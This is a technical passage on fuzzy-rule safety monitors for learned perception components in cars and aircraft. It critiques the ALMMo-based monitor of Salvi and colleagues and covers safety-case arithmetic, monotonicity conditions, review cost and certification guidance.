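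Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2024), in *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, learned the operational design domain from data. They used fuzzy "behaviour oracles" to predict the conditions in which a driving function will meet its requirements. They report a 55% improvement in scalability for a lane-change assistant, which let them deploy the assistant in a broader domain. The 2025 monitor applies the same idea to a single learned component.

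### Rules that appear as data arrive

Jang's ANFIS adjusts the numbers in a fixed set of rules. An evolving fuzzy system also changes the set of rules while it runs. *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (2025) describes this as online adaptation of both structure and parameters. *Autonomous Learning Multi-Model Systems from Data Streams*, by Angelov, Gu and Príncipe, introduced one such system, ALMMo, for classification and forecasting. Salvi and colleagues later extended it.

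ALMMo groups similar records into clouds and makes one rule for each cloud. The mean of a cloud's records, called its prototype, replaces words like "good" and "bad" in the rule's condition. The conclusion is a linear formula, as in a Takagi–Sugeno system. With eight operating conditions o₁ to o₈, rule k is

if o is similar to pₖ, then φₖ = aₖ₀ + aₖ₁o₁ + … + aₖ₈o₈

where pₖ is the prototype and φₖ is the prediction, with 1 for a miss and 0 for none. The membership function measures similarity by distance:

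μₖ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − pₖ‖² / σₖ²)

Here σₖ² is the average squared distance of the cloud's records from the prototype. Membership is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of one σ and 0.1 at three σ. It never reaches zero, so every rule has some influence on every result. The system averages the rules' conclusions, weighted by membership, and rounds the average to 0 or 1.

For each new image, learning goes through these steps:

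1. Predict whether the detector will miss something, then compare the prediction with what happened. This gives a running accuracy on images the rules have not yet learned from.
2. Compare the image's conditions with the mean of all records so far. If they are closer to that mean than every prototype, or farther from it than every prototype, the image qualifies as a new prototype.
3. If a qualifying image is within half a σ of an existing prototype, merge the two. The prototype moves to the midpoint, and the cloud's record count falls by about half. Otherwise, start a new cloud.
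4. If the image does not qualify, add it to the cloud with the nearest prototype and update that cloud's mean.
5. Remove any rule whose average share of the total membership has fallen below a threshold.
6. Adjust the coefficients by a form of least squares that processes one record at a time and changes each rule in proportion to its share.

A new rule starts with the average of the existing rules' coefficients. Salvi and colleagues also let an expert supply prototypes at the start, for example by choosing a typical image of a foggy road.

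The second step can miss unusual conditions because it uses an image's distance from the overall mean but ignores the direction. Suppose the mean brightness is 80 and there are two prototypes, at 78 and 130, which are 2 and 50 away from the mean. An image with a brightness of 40 is 40 away, which falls between those distances, so it joins the cloud around 78 even though no prototype represents dark images. An image with a brightness of 20 is 60 away, so it would start its own cloud. The result also depends on the order of the images, so shuffling the training set may produce different rules.

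The fifth step can delete rules for rare conditions, since a rule for snow has little influence during a long summer. When Angelov and colleagues used ALMMo for classification, they set the threshold to zero so that no rules would be deleted. For forecasting they used 0.1. Because the shares add up to 1, this threshold lets only about ten rules survive in the long run, and their forecasts of stock prices ended with ten or eleven. Salvi and colleagues also ended with ten rules. They mention pruning but don't give their threshold, so the number of rules may reflect the threshold as much as the variety of driving conditions.

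The least-squares update gives old records as much weight as new ones. After a detector is retrained, thousands of records of the old version's mistakes still influence the rules, so a few hundred new images will change them only slowly.

### Ten rules from 6,127 images

The images came from BDD100k, a public collection of driving scenes, and the learned component was YOLOv5, a widely available object detector that its developers had already trained. Salvi and colleagues started with 10,000 images, removed those with undefined labels, and used 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation. They described the conditions in each image with eight features:

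- weather, type of scene and time of day, as words from the data set's labels;
- whether the image is blurry and whether it has low contrast, as yes or no;
- scores for brightness, clearness and contrast, as numbers.

The detector's output for an image counted as wrong if it missed an object. Salvi and colleagues ignored false detections.

Training produced ten data clouds, each with one rule. Two of the rules predict misses, and their prototypes are a city street on a clear night and a city street on an overcast day. The other eight predict no misses, and their prototypes include a city street under overcast skies at dawn or dusk, on a clear day and on a snowy day.

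Anyone can understand and question these descriptions. For example, it is odd that the detector is reliable on a snowy day but unreliable on an overcast one. Perhaps the overcast streets had more traffic, with more small and distant cars to miss. The rules don't show whether this is so, because none of the eight features counts cars. But a reviewer would notice this pattern immediately in the rules, and might miss it in a neural network.

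The rules' conclusions are much harder to read. Each of the ten rules has nine coefficients, one for each feature plus a constant, and Salvi and colleagues don't print these 90 values. A rule's formula can also give different answers within one cloud, although they describe a rule as mapping to reliable or unreliable behaviour.

Take an invented system with brightness b as its only feature and two rules. It is applied to an image with a brightness of 60:

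| | Bright cloud | Dark cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 100 | 15 |
| σ | 20 | 10 |
| Conclusion | 0.9 − 0.006b | 0.9 − 0.005b |
| Conclusion at the prototype | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Membership of the image | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Weight | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Conclusion for the image | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The output is 0.81 × 0.54 + 0.19 × 0.60 = 0.55, which rounds to a predicted miss. The image belongs to the bright cloud, whose rule predicts no miss at the cloud's prototype. Someone who reads only "bright images are reliable" would therefore wrongly expect a prediction of no miss for this image.

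Single coefficients can also mislead. Angelov and colleagues give three of their rules for predicting a share price from the latest opening, highest, lowest and closing prices. The coefficient of the closing price is 0.76 in one rule and 0.11 in another, although the prices in the two prototypes differ by less than 0.05%. The four prices are almost equal, so the data hardly determine how to divide the weight among them. The driving monitor also has two overlapping features, one for low contrast and one for the contrast score.

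The distance formula adds up differences in all eight features. The prototypes of the two unreliable clouds differ by 93 in brightness, 1.1 in contrast and 0.36 in clearness. Without rescaling, brightness accounts for more than 99.9% of the squared distance across these three features, so "similar conditions" mostly means "similar brightness". Salvi and colleagues don't mention rescaling or explain how they turned words like "snowy" into numbers.

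### From prototypes to an operational design domain

Salvi and colleagues used the prototypes to write an operational design domain in the format of ISO 34503, an international standard. The domain includes:

- clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather;
- city streets and highways;
- daytime, dawn or dusk, and night.

Two exceptions exclude the unreliable clouds. One covers clear nights on city streets with a brightness of 18.167, a contrast score of 2.18 and a clearness score of 0.12. The other covers overcast days on city streets with corresponding values of 111.2, 3.284 and 0.48.

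The three lists are easy to read, but they cover more conditions than the clouds support. They allow 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, and eight reliable prototypes can represent at most eight of them. The other 16 or more are in the domain only because each of their words appears in some reliable prototype. For example, the reliable prototypes may include a snowy city street by day and a highway in clear weather, but no snowy highway at night.

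The exceptions, by contrast, are too narrow. Taken literally, the first one excludes only images with a brightness of exactly 18.167, which is practically none. To use it, an engineer has to decide how close to the prototype an image must be to be excluded. The membership function could provide a limit, such as a membership above 0.5, but the written specification doesn't include one.

Mislabelled images can also affect the specification. Salvi and colleagues print one training example that is labelled "highway" and "daytime" but has almost exactly the same brightness, contrast and clearness as the excluded night prototype. The image is very dark for daytime, so the "daytime" label may be wrong. They acknowledge that the prototypes depend heavily on label quality, and that a single prototype may represent its cloud badly.

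### Eighteen missed cars an hour

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Salvi and colleagues used their clouds as evidence in a safety case for a car approaching a stopped car. They followed a published template that breaks collision risk into rates that engineers can estimate separately.

For each of the eight reliable clouds, they multiplied the cloud's share of all images by the share of its images with a hazardous miss, meaning a missed object in the region that matters for braking. They included a margin for sampling error. The sum over the clouds is 0.23. They then assumed a speed of 40 km/h, ten frames per second and a stopped car every 500 metres. The car travels 1.1 metres per frame, so the chance of meeting a stopped car in any one frame is 1.1 / 500, or 0.0022. Finally, they assumed that every miss leads to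 a crash:

0.23 × 0.0022 × 1 = 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame

At 36,000 frames an hour, this amounts to about 18 misses an hour. The same figure follows more directly from the vehicle missing 23% of the 80 stopped cars it meets in an hour. Salvi and colleagues don't set an acceptable limit. They leave a safety expert to compare the result with one and ask for more training if the result is too high.

The 0.23 comes only from clouds classified as reliable. A cloud counts as reliable if the rule's output rounds to 0, which can happen even if the detector misses something in nearly half of the images. The true rate within the domain is somewhat higher than 0.23, because the sum is divided by the total number of images, including those in the excluded clouds. If a tenth of the images are in those clouds, the rate is 0.26.

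Eighteen crashes an hour would be absurd, and the assumption that every miss causes one is far too pessimistic. The car has a tracker that remembers detected objects, and it loses a car only after nine missed frames in a row. Five more missed frames then lead to a crash. What matters is the chance of missing the same car in 14 consecutive frames, or 1.4 seconds, and this depends almost entirely on whether misses persist:

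| Assumption about misses | Chance of missing 14 given frames |
|---|---|
| Each frame is independent | 0.0000000013 |
| After one miss, the next frame is a miss 90% of the time | 0.06 |
| The detector misses a car in every frame or in none | 0.23 |

The first and last results differ by a factor of more than 100 million. Independence between frames is implausible, since a dark car on a dark street looks much the same a tenth of a second later. Measuring how long misses last would require video instead of still images, and it would improve the safety case far more than a more precise estimate of the 0.23 figure.

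The study's own figures also conflict. In its benchmark, only about 0.4% to 0.6% of the validation images have a hazardous miss, roughly a fiftieth of the 23% used in the safety case. Using 0.57% instead would lower the calculated crash rate from 18 an hour to about one every two hours. Salvi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Three numbers for a monitor

To compare their monitor with others, Salvi and colleagues used three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplest version, an output is either right or wrong and the monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't. The measures are then shares of all images:

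- safety gain: the output is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm;
- residual hazard: the output is wrong and the monitor stays silent;
- availability cost: the output is right and the monitor raises an alarm.

The safety gain divided by the share of wrong outputs is the proportion of errors that the monitor catches. The availability cost divided by the share of right outputs is the false-alarm rate.

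Every wrong output either triggers an alarm or doesn't, so

safety gain + residual hazard = share of wrong outputs

The right-hand side depends only on the component and the images, so the safety gain and residual hazard must add up to the same total for all monitors tested on the same images. The results of the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues are consistent with this. The total is 0.202 for each of the three monitors and within 0.001 of that for every combination of them.

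The monitor by Salvi and colleagues competed with three standard classifiers, trained on the same conditions, and with alarms at random. These are the published results for missed objects of any kind, with the sum added:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Sum | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.2018 | 0.1942 | 0.396 | 0.2357 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.1846 | 0.2902 | 0.475 | 0.2082 |
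| Decision tree | 0.1935 | 0.2209 | 0.414 | 0.2064 |
| Neural network | 0.0327 | 0.4422 | 0.475 | 0.0497 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.0175 | 0.3968 | 0.414 | 0.0145 |

According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor achieved "a better increase in safety" than other monitors. In the table, however, it has the lowest safety gain of the five, less than a tenth of the gain from random alarms. Its advantage is the lowest availability cost, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an availability cost of zero, and the fuzzy monitor is not far from that.

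The sums are also unequal, so the rows can't all describe the same images in the same way. Salvi and colleagues tested only on the 87% of validation images within their operational design domain. If that was 2,291 images, the rates for naive Bayes and the neural network correspond to whole numbers of images, with 1,088 wrong outputs each. The rates for the decision tree and the fuzzy rules also give 1,088 wrong outputs, but only when multiplied by 2,626, the size of the full validation set. The simplest explanation is that all monitors ran on the same 2,291 images and someone divided some of the counts by the wrong total.

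The random monitor's results support this reading. Multiplying its rates by 2,626 gives 1,149 alarms, or 50.2% of 2,291 images, as expected from coin tosses. It remains unclear why its wrong outputs total 1,040 instead of 1,088.

### Were the alarms better than chance?

The reconstructed counts allow a fairer comparison than the published rates:

| Monitor | Alarms | Misses caught | Share of alarms that were right |
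|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 1,149 | 530 | 46% |
| Naive Bayes | 900 | 423 | 47% |
| Decision tree | 1,050 | 508 | 48% |
| Neural network | 189 | 75 | 40% |
| Fuzzy rules | 84 | 46 | 55% |

The detector missed something in 1,088 of 2,291 images, or 47%, so an alarm raised at random would be right 47% of the time. Naive Bayes and the decision tree did no better, and the neural network did worse. The fuzzy monitor's alarms were right most often, 46 times out of 84. Random alarms would be right about 40 times out of 84, and would be right 46 or more times in about one trial in ten.

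Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to the operational design domain, which they say leaves little for a monitor to improve. The counts contradict this. The detector still missed something in 1,088 of the images within the domain, nearly half, and the fuzzy monitor gave no warning for 1,042 of them.

The second test counted only hazardous misses. There were 13 in the same images, or 10 according to the random monitor's figures. The last column shows how many each monitor would have caught by raising the same number of alarms at random.

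| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Alarms | Caught | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.431 | 1,136 | 4 of 10 | 5.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.391 | 900 | 5 of 13 | 5.1 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.396 | 1,042 | 3 of 13 | 5.9 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.769 | 1,772 | 11 of 13 | 10.1 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.032 | 84 | 0 of 13 | 0.5 |

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the 13 hazardous misses, but a monitor raising equally few alarms at random would also catch none about 60% of the time. The neural network caught 11, but it raised an alarm in 77% of the images, so its result is no better than chance either. Thirteen misses are too few to rank the monitors.

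The two tests suggest that the eight features contain little information about this detector's misses. Four quite different methods learned from them, and none clearly did better than chance. The features include neither the number of cars in an image nor their distance, yet an image with twenty distant cars is more likely to contain a missed car than an image with a single car nearby, whatever the weather.

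The tests also use one fixed alarm threshold for each monitor, so the results don't separate how well a monitor predicts misses from how readily it raises an alarm. ALMMo's output is a graded number before rounding, so an engineer could lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 to catch more misses, with more false alarms. A ROC curve for each monitor would have shown whether ALMMo's fuzzy output ranks images better than the other monitors' outputs do. The graded output could also serve as a confidence level, but Salvi and colleagues report neither its calibration nor the running accuracy from training.

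### From frames to journeys

Even correct results per frame can make a monitor look better than it is. Guerin and colleagues showed this in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. Their monitor triggered an emergency stop if an image had too little contrast or if the detected objects appeared implausibly between frames. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and rain, and evaluated the monitor in two ways:

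| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Counted by frame, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors at little cost. Counted by accident, it prevented only half, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The cost rose so sharply because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. (The sums differ here for a good reason, since the two rows count different things.)

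On the reconstructed counts, the fuzzy monitor raised false alarms on 38 of 2,291 images, or 1.7%. If these were spread evenly over a drive at ten frames per second, there would be one every six seconds, and a car that braked each time would be useless. But weather, scene and time of day change slowly, so the alarms would probably come in long blocks, with none for an hour and then many on one dark street. Blocks would be much easier to handle, for example by asking the driver to take over once. Only a test on continuous drives could show how the alarms are distributed.

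A false alarm can also be dangerous. In a third experiment, Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that checks emergency landing sites for a drone. If the monitor wrongly rejects the only safe site, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is. The safety gain for a single image can then be negative, and the simple version of the measure, based on right and wrong outputs, can't represent that.

### Other fuzzy systems of 2025

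Fuzzy inference can also help produce a perception system's output instead of rating it. *Perception and sensor fusion in environments with uncertainty using Fuzzy Inference Systems* (Sang, 2025) describes three such systems. One combined camera and sonar data to steer an underwater vehicle along a pipeline. Another adjusted the settings of a lane detector in bad weather, and a third combined camera and laser data, pixel by pixel, to find the drivable part of a snowy or wet road. Such systems still need a monitor, because their fuzzy rules can be wrong too.

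A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no fuzzy monitor of a learned component other than the one by Salvi and colleagues. The search didn't cover monitors for language models.

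## Hand-written and learned rules as evidence in a safety case

Mladenovski tested only hand-written rules for the flight-control network, and Salvi and colleagues tested only learned rules for the car's object detector, so neither experiment shows which kind gives better confidence levels on the same task. A safety case also needs an explanation of why each rule should hold in future, and this explanation has to be different for hand-written and learned rules.

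### Where a rule gets its justification

A hand-written rule is justified by its designer's reasoning. For example, "if the sample is far from every neuron, confidence is low" makes sense because the network has learned nothing about that region. A reviewer can question this reasoning without seeing any data. The numbers are harder to defend, because the reasoning doesn't determine the distance at which "far" begins. Designers usually choose that distance by trial, as Mladenovski did with his curves, so the recordings from those trials become part of the justification.

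The evidence for a learned rule is the set of records it was learned from. The rule should hold for new cases if they resemble the records, the labels are right and there are enough records. But it may fit the records for a reason that nobody knows. Suppose all the night images came from one car with a badly focused camera. The rule "at night, the detector is unreliable" would fit those records well but could be wrong for other cars.

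*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and vehicles with learned components, warns against combining evidence without considering whether it is independent. If engineers fit the rules and the detector to the same images, neither will have been fitted to conditions missing from those images. Hand-written rules can also lack independence, because an engineer who overlooked a hazard when designing the component may overlook it again when writing the rules.

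### Expert rules with fitted curves

A designer can also keep an expert's rules and fit only the membership functions. Van Broekhoven (2007), in *Monotonicity aspects of linguistic fuzzy models*, tried this with models that rate how well a stretch of stream suits a species of small water animal. Each model uses the stream's width and speed and one measure of water quality. The rules and initial membership functions came from expert knowledge. The data allowed an objective test of 48 models, and 16 did well.

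A genetic algorithm then searched for better membership functions. It started with 100 random candidates, combined and mutated the better ones, and repeated this for up to 1,000 generations. In the bounded version, a value could fully fit a word only if it had originally fitted that word to a degree of at least 0.5. The free version fixed only the number of sets.

With the triangles used for monitor readings, the bounded search would let "good" be completely true up to a reading of at most 0.25. That would prevent fitting from stretching "good" to 0.6, as it did in the earlier example, but it would also prevent the perfect fit that the stretching achieved.

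Both searches improved all 48 models on the error measure they were minimising. But Van Broekhoven measured this on the same 445 records that the search had used, and ran each search 100 times and picked the best result. The improvement shows that the search worked, but the models may be no better on other streams. The experiment also doesn't compare hand-written rules with learned ones, because the rules stayed the same throughout. Its main lesson is that the free search was unsuitable if the models had to stay interpretable. Van Broekhoven concluded that expert knowledge was necessary both for the rules and for the limits on the search.

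### Rare failures

Most monitoring records describe ordinary conditions, so the error measure in the stream experiment gives every region of the input space the same total weight, however many records the region contains. Suppose a monitoring record has 10,000 moments in which both readings were good and four in which both were bad. Ordinary least squares would give the four bad moments 0.04% of the weight. With equal weight for each region, each bad moment counts as much as 2,500 good ones. The bad moments then have a substantial effect on the fitted rules, but a single wrong label among the four distorts the fit as much as 2,500 wrong labels among the good moments.

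The measure also counts how many categories an answer is off by, so "high" instead of "low" is twice as bad as "medium" instead of "low". A simple percentage of correct answers would treat the two mistakes as equal, a flaw Assilian had noticed when comparing controllers. The measure ignores the direction of a mistake, and Van Broekhoven suggests changing it if one direction is worse. It is usually worse for a confidence level to be too high than too low.

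Weighting doesn't help if a combination of readings has no records. Until an expert's rule for that combination has fired in a test, only the expert's argument supports the rule, and this should be stated in the safety case.

Simulation can fill some of these gaps for both kinds of rule. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) examines a neural network that keeps an uncrewed aircraft on the centre line as it taxis along a runway. One set of training images, which people had put together from typical taxi runs, didn't cover an aircraft entering the runway halfway along. The researchers' tool builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next simulation. It can concentrate on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where another run is most informative. Each run takes about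 three minutes, so a thousand take about two days.

### Properties that hold for every reading

Tests cover only some combinations of readings, but a few properties can be proved for every combination. The proofs depend on the form of the rules, not on whether they were hand-written or learned.

The simplest property is that every combination of readings produces an output. In the two-monitor rule base, some rule always fires with a strength of at least 0.5. This holds for any number of monitors if the triangles are the same, the table is complete and AND takes the minimum. If AND takes the product, the guaranteed strength for four monitors is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The Wang–Mendel method may leave some cells of the table empty, but a program can easily find them.

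The rules that Salvi and colleagues learned always give an answer, because membership in their data clouds never falls to zero. This guarantee means little, because they give an answer even when no rule really applies. If an image's conditions are ten σ away from every prototype, its membership in each cloud is about 0.01, but the averaging scales these values up to a full answer. A monitor could reveal such cases by also reporting the total membership before scaling.

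Another useful property is that no two rules contradict each other. A table with one conclusion per cell satisfies this automatically, but a list of shorter rules may not. Take the rules "if reading 1 is bad, confidence is low" and "if reading 2 is good, confidence is high". For readings of 1 and 0, both rules fire at full strength and the centroid is 0.5, which looks like moderate confidence. A program can compare every pair of rules (3,240 pairs for 81 rules) and flag those that can fire strongly together but reach very different conclusions.

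This check doesn't suit rules based on data clouds, because all of them fire for every input and their linear formulas almost always give different numbers. A reviewer would instead have to look for prototypes that are close together but whose rules give very different predictions.

### When a worse reading raises confidence

Confidence should never rise when one reading gets worse and the others stay the same. A system with this property is called monotone. The two-monitor rule base from the steam-engine section is not monotone, even though none of its rules gives a higher confidence for a worse category.

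Keep reading 2 at 0.15, which is good to the degree 0.7 and normal to the degree 0.3. When reading 1 is 0.25, it is good and normal to the degree 0.5 each. The strongest rule for high confidence then has a strength of 0.5, and the rule for medium confidence has a strength of 0.3. The weighted average of peaks is

(0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.656

If reading 1 worsens to 0.5, it is completely normal. The rule "normal and good" now supports high confidence with a strength of 0.7, while the strength for medium confidence is still 0.3:

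(0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 1.0 = 0.675

This happens because the system merges rules with the same conclusion by taking their maximum. When reading 1 is 0.25, it belongs partly to each of two categories that both lead to high confidence, but the maximum includes only one of them. When reading 1 is 0.5, it belongs entirely to one category. The table shows the same change for other methods, again with reading 2 at 0.15.

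| Reading 1 | Minimum, weighted peaks | Minimum, centroid | Product, centroid | Takagi–Sugeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.15 | 0.675 | 0.666 | 0.719 | 0.728 |
| 0.25 | 0.656 | 0.654 | 0.683 | 0.713 |
| 0.35 | 0.675 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.698 |
| 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.675 |
| 0.75 | 0.538 | 0.535 | 0.565 | 0.550 |
| 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.416 | 0.433 | 0.425 |

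With the minimum, confidence dips at a reading of 0.25 and then rises as the reading gets worse. Although the rise is small, with a threshold of 0.66 the system would treat the component as trustworthy at readings of 0.15 and 0.35 but not at 0.25. A reviewer who found this in a test would have good reason to doubt the rest of the design.

### Conditions for a monotone system

Van Broekhoven proved that, for some rule bases with two inputs, no choice of output sets prevents this failure if AND takes the minimum and the system uses the centroid. One such case is when three of four neighbouring rules share a conclusion and the fourth has the next one, as in the example above.

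Van Broekhoven and De Baets (2009), in *Only Smooth Rule Bases Can Generate Monotone Mamdani–Assilian Models Under Center-of-Gravity Defuzzification*, worked out which Mamdani systems are monotone. They assume triangular or trapezoidal sets whose degrees add up to 1 everywhere, a rule table that is itself monotone, and the centroid. The further conditions depend on the number of readings:

- With one reading, the product works with any output sets. The minimum and the Łukasiewicz rule also work if the sloping sides of the output sets in the rules are all equally wide.
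- With two readings, the designer should use the product and a smooth rule base. "Smooth" means that moving one reading to the neighbouring category changes the conclusion by one level at most.
- With three readings, the same conditions apply, and the output sets in the rules must also have the same shape.

The product has to replace the minimum both in combining a rule's conditions and in applying the firing strength to the output set. The product shrinks the set in proportion to the firing strength, whereas the minimum would cut off its top. Changing to the product is enough for the two-monitor rule base because the rule base is smooth and its three output triangles are identical. In the table, the confidence level then stays flat between 0.25 and 0.50 but never rises.

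The proofs for the centroid cover at most three readings, so they don't apply to Mladenovski's system, which has four monitors and uses smooth curves instead of triangles. A designer can still search for violations numerically. With four readings in steps of 0.01, a program has to check about 104 million combinations, which is feasible, but with ten readings the search would be infeasible.

A designer who wants to keep the minimum could use the mean of maximum instead of the centroid. Van Broekhoven proved that this combination is monotone for any smooth rule base and any number of readings. In the example, the output stays at 0.75 until reading 1 approaches 0.75, then drops to 0.50. The output still jumps, as it did for the steam engine, but never in the wrong direction.

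Requiring smoothness excludes some sensible safety rules. Suppose a designer decides that any bad reading makes confidence low. "Good and normal" still gives high confidence, but "good and bad" now gives low confidence, a drop of two levels in one step. If reading 2 is 0.85 and reading 1 worsens from 0 to 0.25, the confidence level rises from 0.400 to 0.413, even with the product. An extra category between "normal" and "bad" would allow a more gradual change but would make the table larger.

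### A simpler guarantee for learned constants

A Takagi–Sugeno system with constant conclusions avoids most of these difficulties. If it uses the product for AND and triangular membership functions that add up to 1, its output interpolates linearly between neighbouring cells of the rule table. The output is then monotone if no cell's constant is higher than that of a neighbouring cell with a better reading. This holds for any number of monitors, even if the table isn't smooth. For the rule that any bad reading makes confidence low, the output falls from 0.400 to 0.363 in the case where the Mamdani system's output rose.

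A reviewer has to compare 12 pairs of constants for two monitors and 216 for four. A learning algorithm can also enforce the condition, because each comparison is a simple inequality that can be added to least squares as a constraint. If the best fit breaks the condition somewhere, the constrained fit will match the records slightly less well. The designer then has to decide whether the unconstrained fit reflected noise or a real effect.

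Linear formulas lose this guarantee. Take a single reading x and two rules:

- if x is good, confidence is 0.6 − 0.2x;
- if x is normal, confidence is 0.9 − 0.6x.

Both formulas fall as x rises, and each gives 0.6 at the peak of its own set. But halfway between the peaks, at x = 0.25, they give 0.55 and 0.75, which average 0.65. Confidence therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.65 before falling back, and checking each rule separately would not reveal this.

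Monotonicity is also the wrong requirement for some readings. In the 2004 design, a large distance to neurons that aren't neighbours can be a sign of a healthy network. For readings like brightness, both extremes can be bad. The safety case should therefore claim monotonicity only for readings where a higher value is always worse. Proving monotonicity doesn't establish calibration, which needs separate evidence.

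### The cost of review

A small set of hand-written rules is quick to review. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each rule, 9 rules take an hour and a half, and 81 rules take about two working days. A full table for eight monitors has 6,561 rules and would take more than half a year. By then the reviewer would probably be approving rules on the assumption that they follow the same pattern as earlier ones, and could miss an exception.

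A learned system may have far fewer rules, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier to review. The prototypes of the ten rules that Salvi and colleagues learned take minutes to read, but a reviewer can't judge the 90 coefficients one at a time. It is more useful to plot the output against each reading and to check a sample of the labels, the conditions missing from the data, and settings such as the threshold for deleting a rule.

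Checking each rule against data takes many cases, whether the rules are hand-written or learned. Suppose the component is right in 80% of the cases covered by one rule, and a change reduces this to 70%. A standard statistical test needs about 300 cases before the change and 300 after it to detect the drop four times out of five. For 81 rules, that is about 24,300 cases for each version of the component. At three minutes per simulated run, as with the taxiing aircraft, one version would take 50 days on one computer. Grouping similar rules would reduce the number of cases, but could hide a problem with a single rule.

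### After the component changes

Retraining the component can make both kinds of rule wrong even if the monitor is unchanged. A hand-written rule about the outside world, such as "thick fog makes the camera unreliable", will often still hold, but its effect may be too strong or too weak because the new version may handle fog differently. A rule about the component's internal values is more likely to become wrong, since a distance of 2 may be normal for one network and extreme for the next. The rule "a large distance is bad" remains reasonable, but somebody has to work out again what counts as large.

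Learned rules describe the mistakes of the version that produced the records. If the images and their correct labels are still available, engineers can run the new version on them, recalculate the monitor readings and fit the rules again. This takes much less work than collecting new data. If the records contain only the old readings and whether the old output was right, engineers can't update them, and they are of little use for the new version.

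*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends analysing the impact of every change that could affect safety, including retraining, a new sensor and a software library update. Small changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to the system's core behaviour may need a new evaluation. It also cautions against releasing an update merely because its average benchmark score is better. This caution applies to monitors because a new detector may make fewer mistakes overall, but in conditions where the old rules report high confidence.

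Rules that keep learning during operation make a safety case harder to support, because the version in use may never have been tested. One solution is to let the rules learn in the background, without affecting the system's output, and to release a frozen copy after review. The system then adapts more slowly, but the safety case describes the rules that are running.

### Who answers for a wrong rule

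A hand-written rule can have a named author and a recorded reason. If the rule is wrong, an investigator can check whether the reason was bad, conditions changed, or someone mistyped the rule. This advantage disappears if nobody recorded the reason. A rule whose author has left may then be harder to explain than a learned rule with complete records.

An algorithm produces a learned rule, but people choose and label the training records, set the algorithm's parameters and approve the result. If a night image is labelled "daytime", the person who made the mistake may work for another organisation that never offered its data for safety use. The organisation that puts the monitor into service therefore has to name someone who accepts responsibility for the data as well as the software.

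*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against blaming an accident only on the last component to make a visible error, since integration, supervision and management decisions may also have contributed. It calls for logs that identify the software versions, the proposed and executed actions, and any intervention. For a fuzzy monitor, the log should also include the readings and the firing strengths, because many different combinations of these can produce the same confidence level.

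### What aviation guidance asked for

In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on certifying simple systems with machine learning. He and Schumann list the objectives they considered relevant to a network that guides an aircraft. Several of them would affect a fuzzy monitor with learned rules if the agency treated it as a machine-learning component too:

- identify the range of inputs and operating conditions that determines the choice of data;
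- make sure that the labels are correct;
- provide quantifiable guarantees of how well the result generalises to new data;
- show that the training process is reproducible;
- evaluate the trained model on test data;
- decide whether remaining gaps require additional measures to reduce risk.

A learned monitor would then need much of the same evidence as the network it monitors. The stream experiment would fail the requirement for separate test data because it scored its models on the data used to fit them. The safety case would also need to address ALMMo's dependence on the order of the records.

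A separate standard for aircraft, ASTM F3269, describes an architecture in which a monitor checks an untrusted component during flight. If the component fails the check, a switch hands control to a trusted but more limited fallback. According to He and Schumann, the monitor is traditional software that engineers certify separately. Hand-written fuzzy rules fit that description fairly well. A fixed copy of learned rules is also ordinary code when it runs, but certifying the code doesn't show that the learned values are right.

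He and Schumann describe a compromise for their taxiing aircraft. The simulations show where each of two neural networks performs well, and engineers encode these regions as logical formulas. The monitor checks the formulas during operation. If the active network fails a check, the monitor tries the other network before using the fallback. The content of the formulas comes from data, but their form is fixed and can be inspected, much like a fuzzy rule base learned before release.

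The guidance dates from 2021, so a new project has to use EASA's current text. Depending on the product, IEC 61508 on functional safety, IEC 61131-7 on programming fuzzy controllers, or ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles may also apply.

### Thresholds, responses and deadlines

A confidence level, however accurate, improves safety only if the system acts on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists five things designers should specify for every condition they monitor. The examples are for a car's object detector.

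| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | the detector finds any car within 40 m |
| Signal and update rate | confidence level, ten times a second |
| Threshold | below 0.95 three times in a row |
| Response and deadline | full braking within 2.6 seconds |
| Authority | the car brakes by itself; a person decides when to resume |

The threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If the system uses the component's output, it risks the cost of a wrong output. If it switches to the fallback, it always pays the cost of the interruption. Using the output is better if the probability that it is right exceeds

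1 − (cost of the fallback) / (cost of a wrong output)

If a wrong output is 20 times as costly as an interruption, the threshold is 0.95. This calculation works only with calibrated probabilities.

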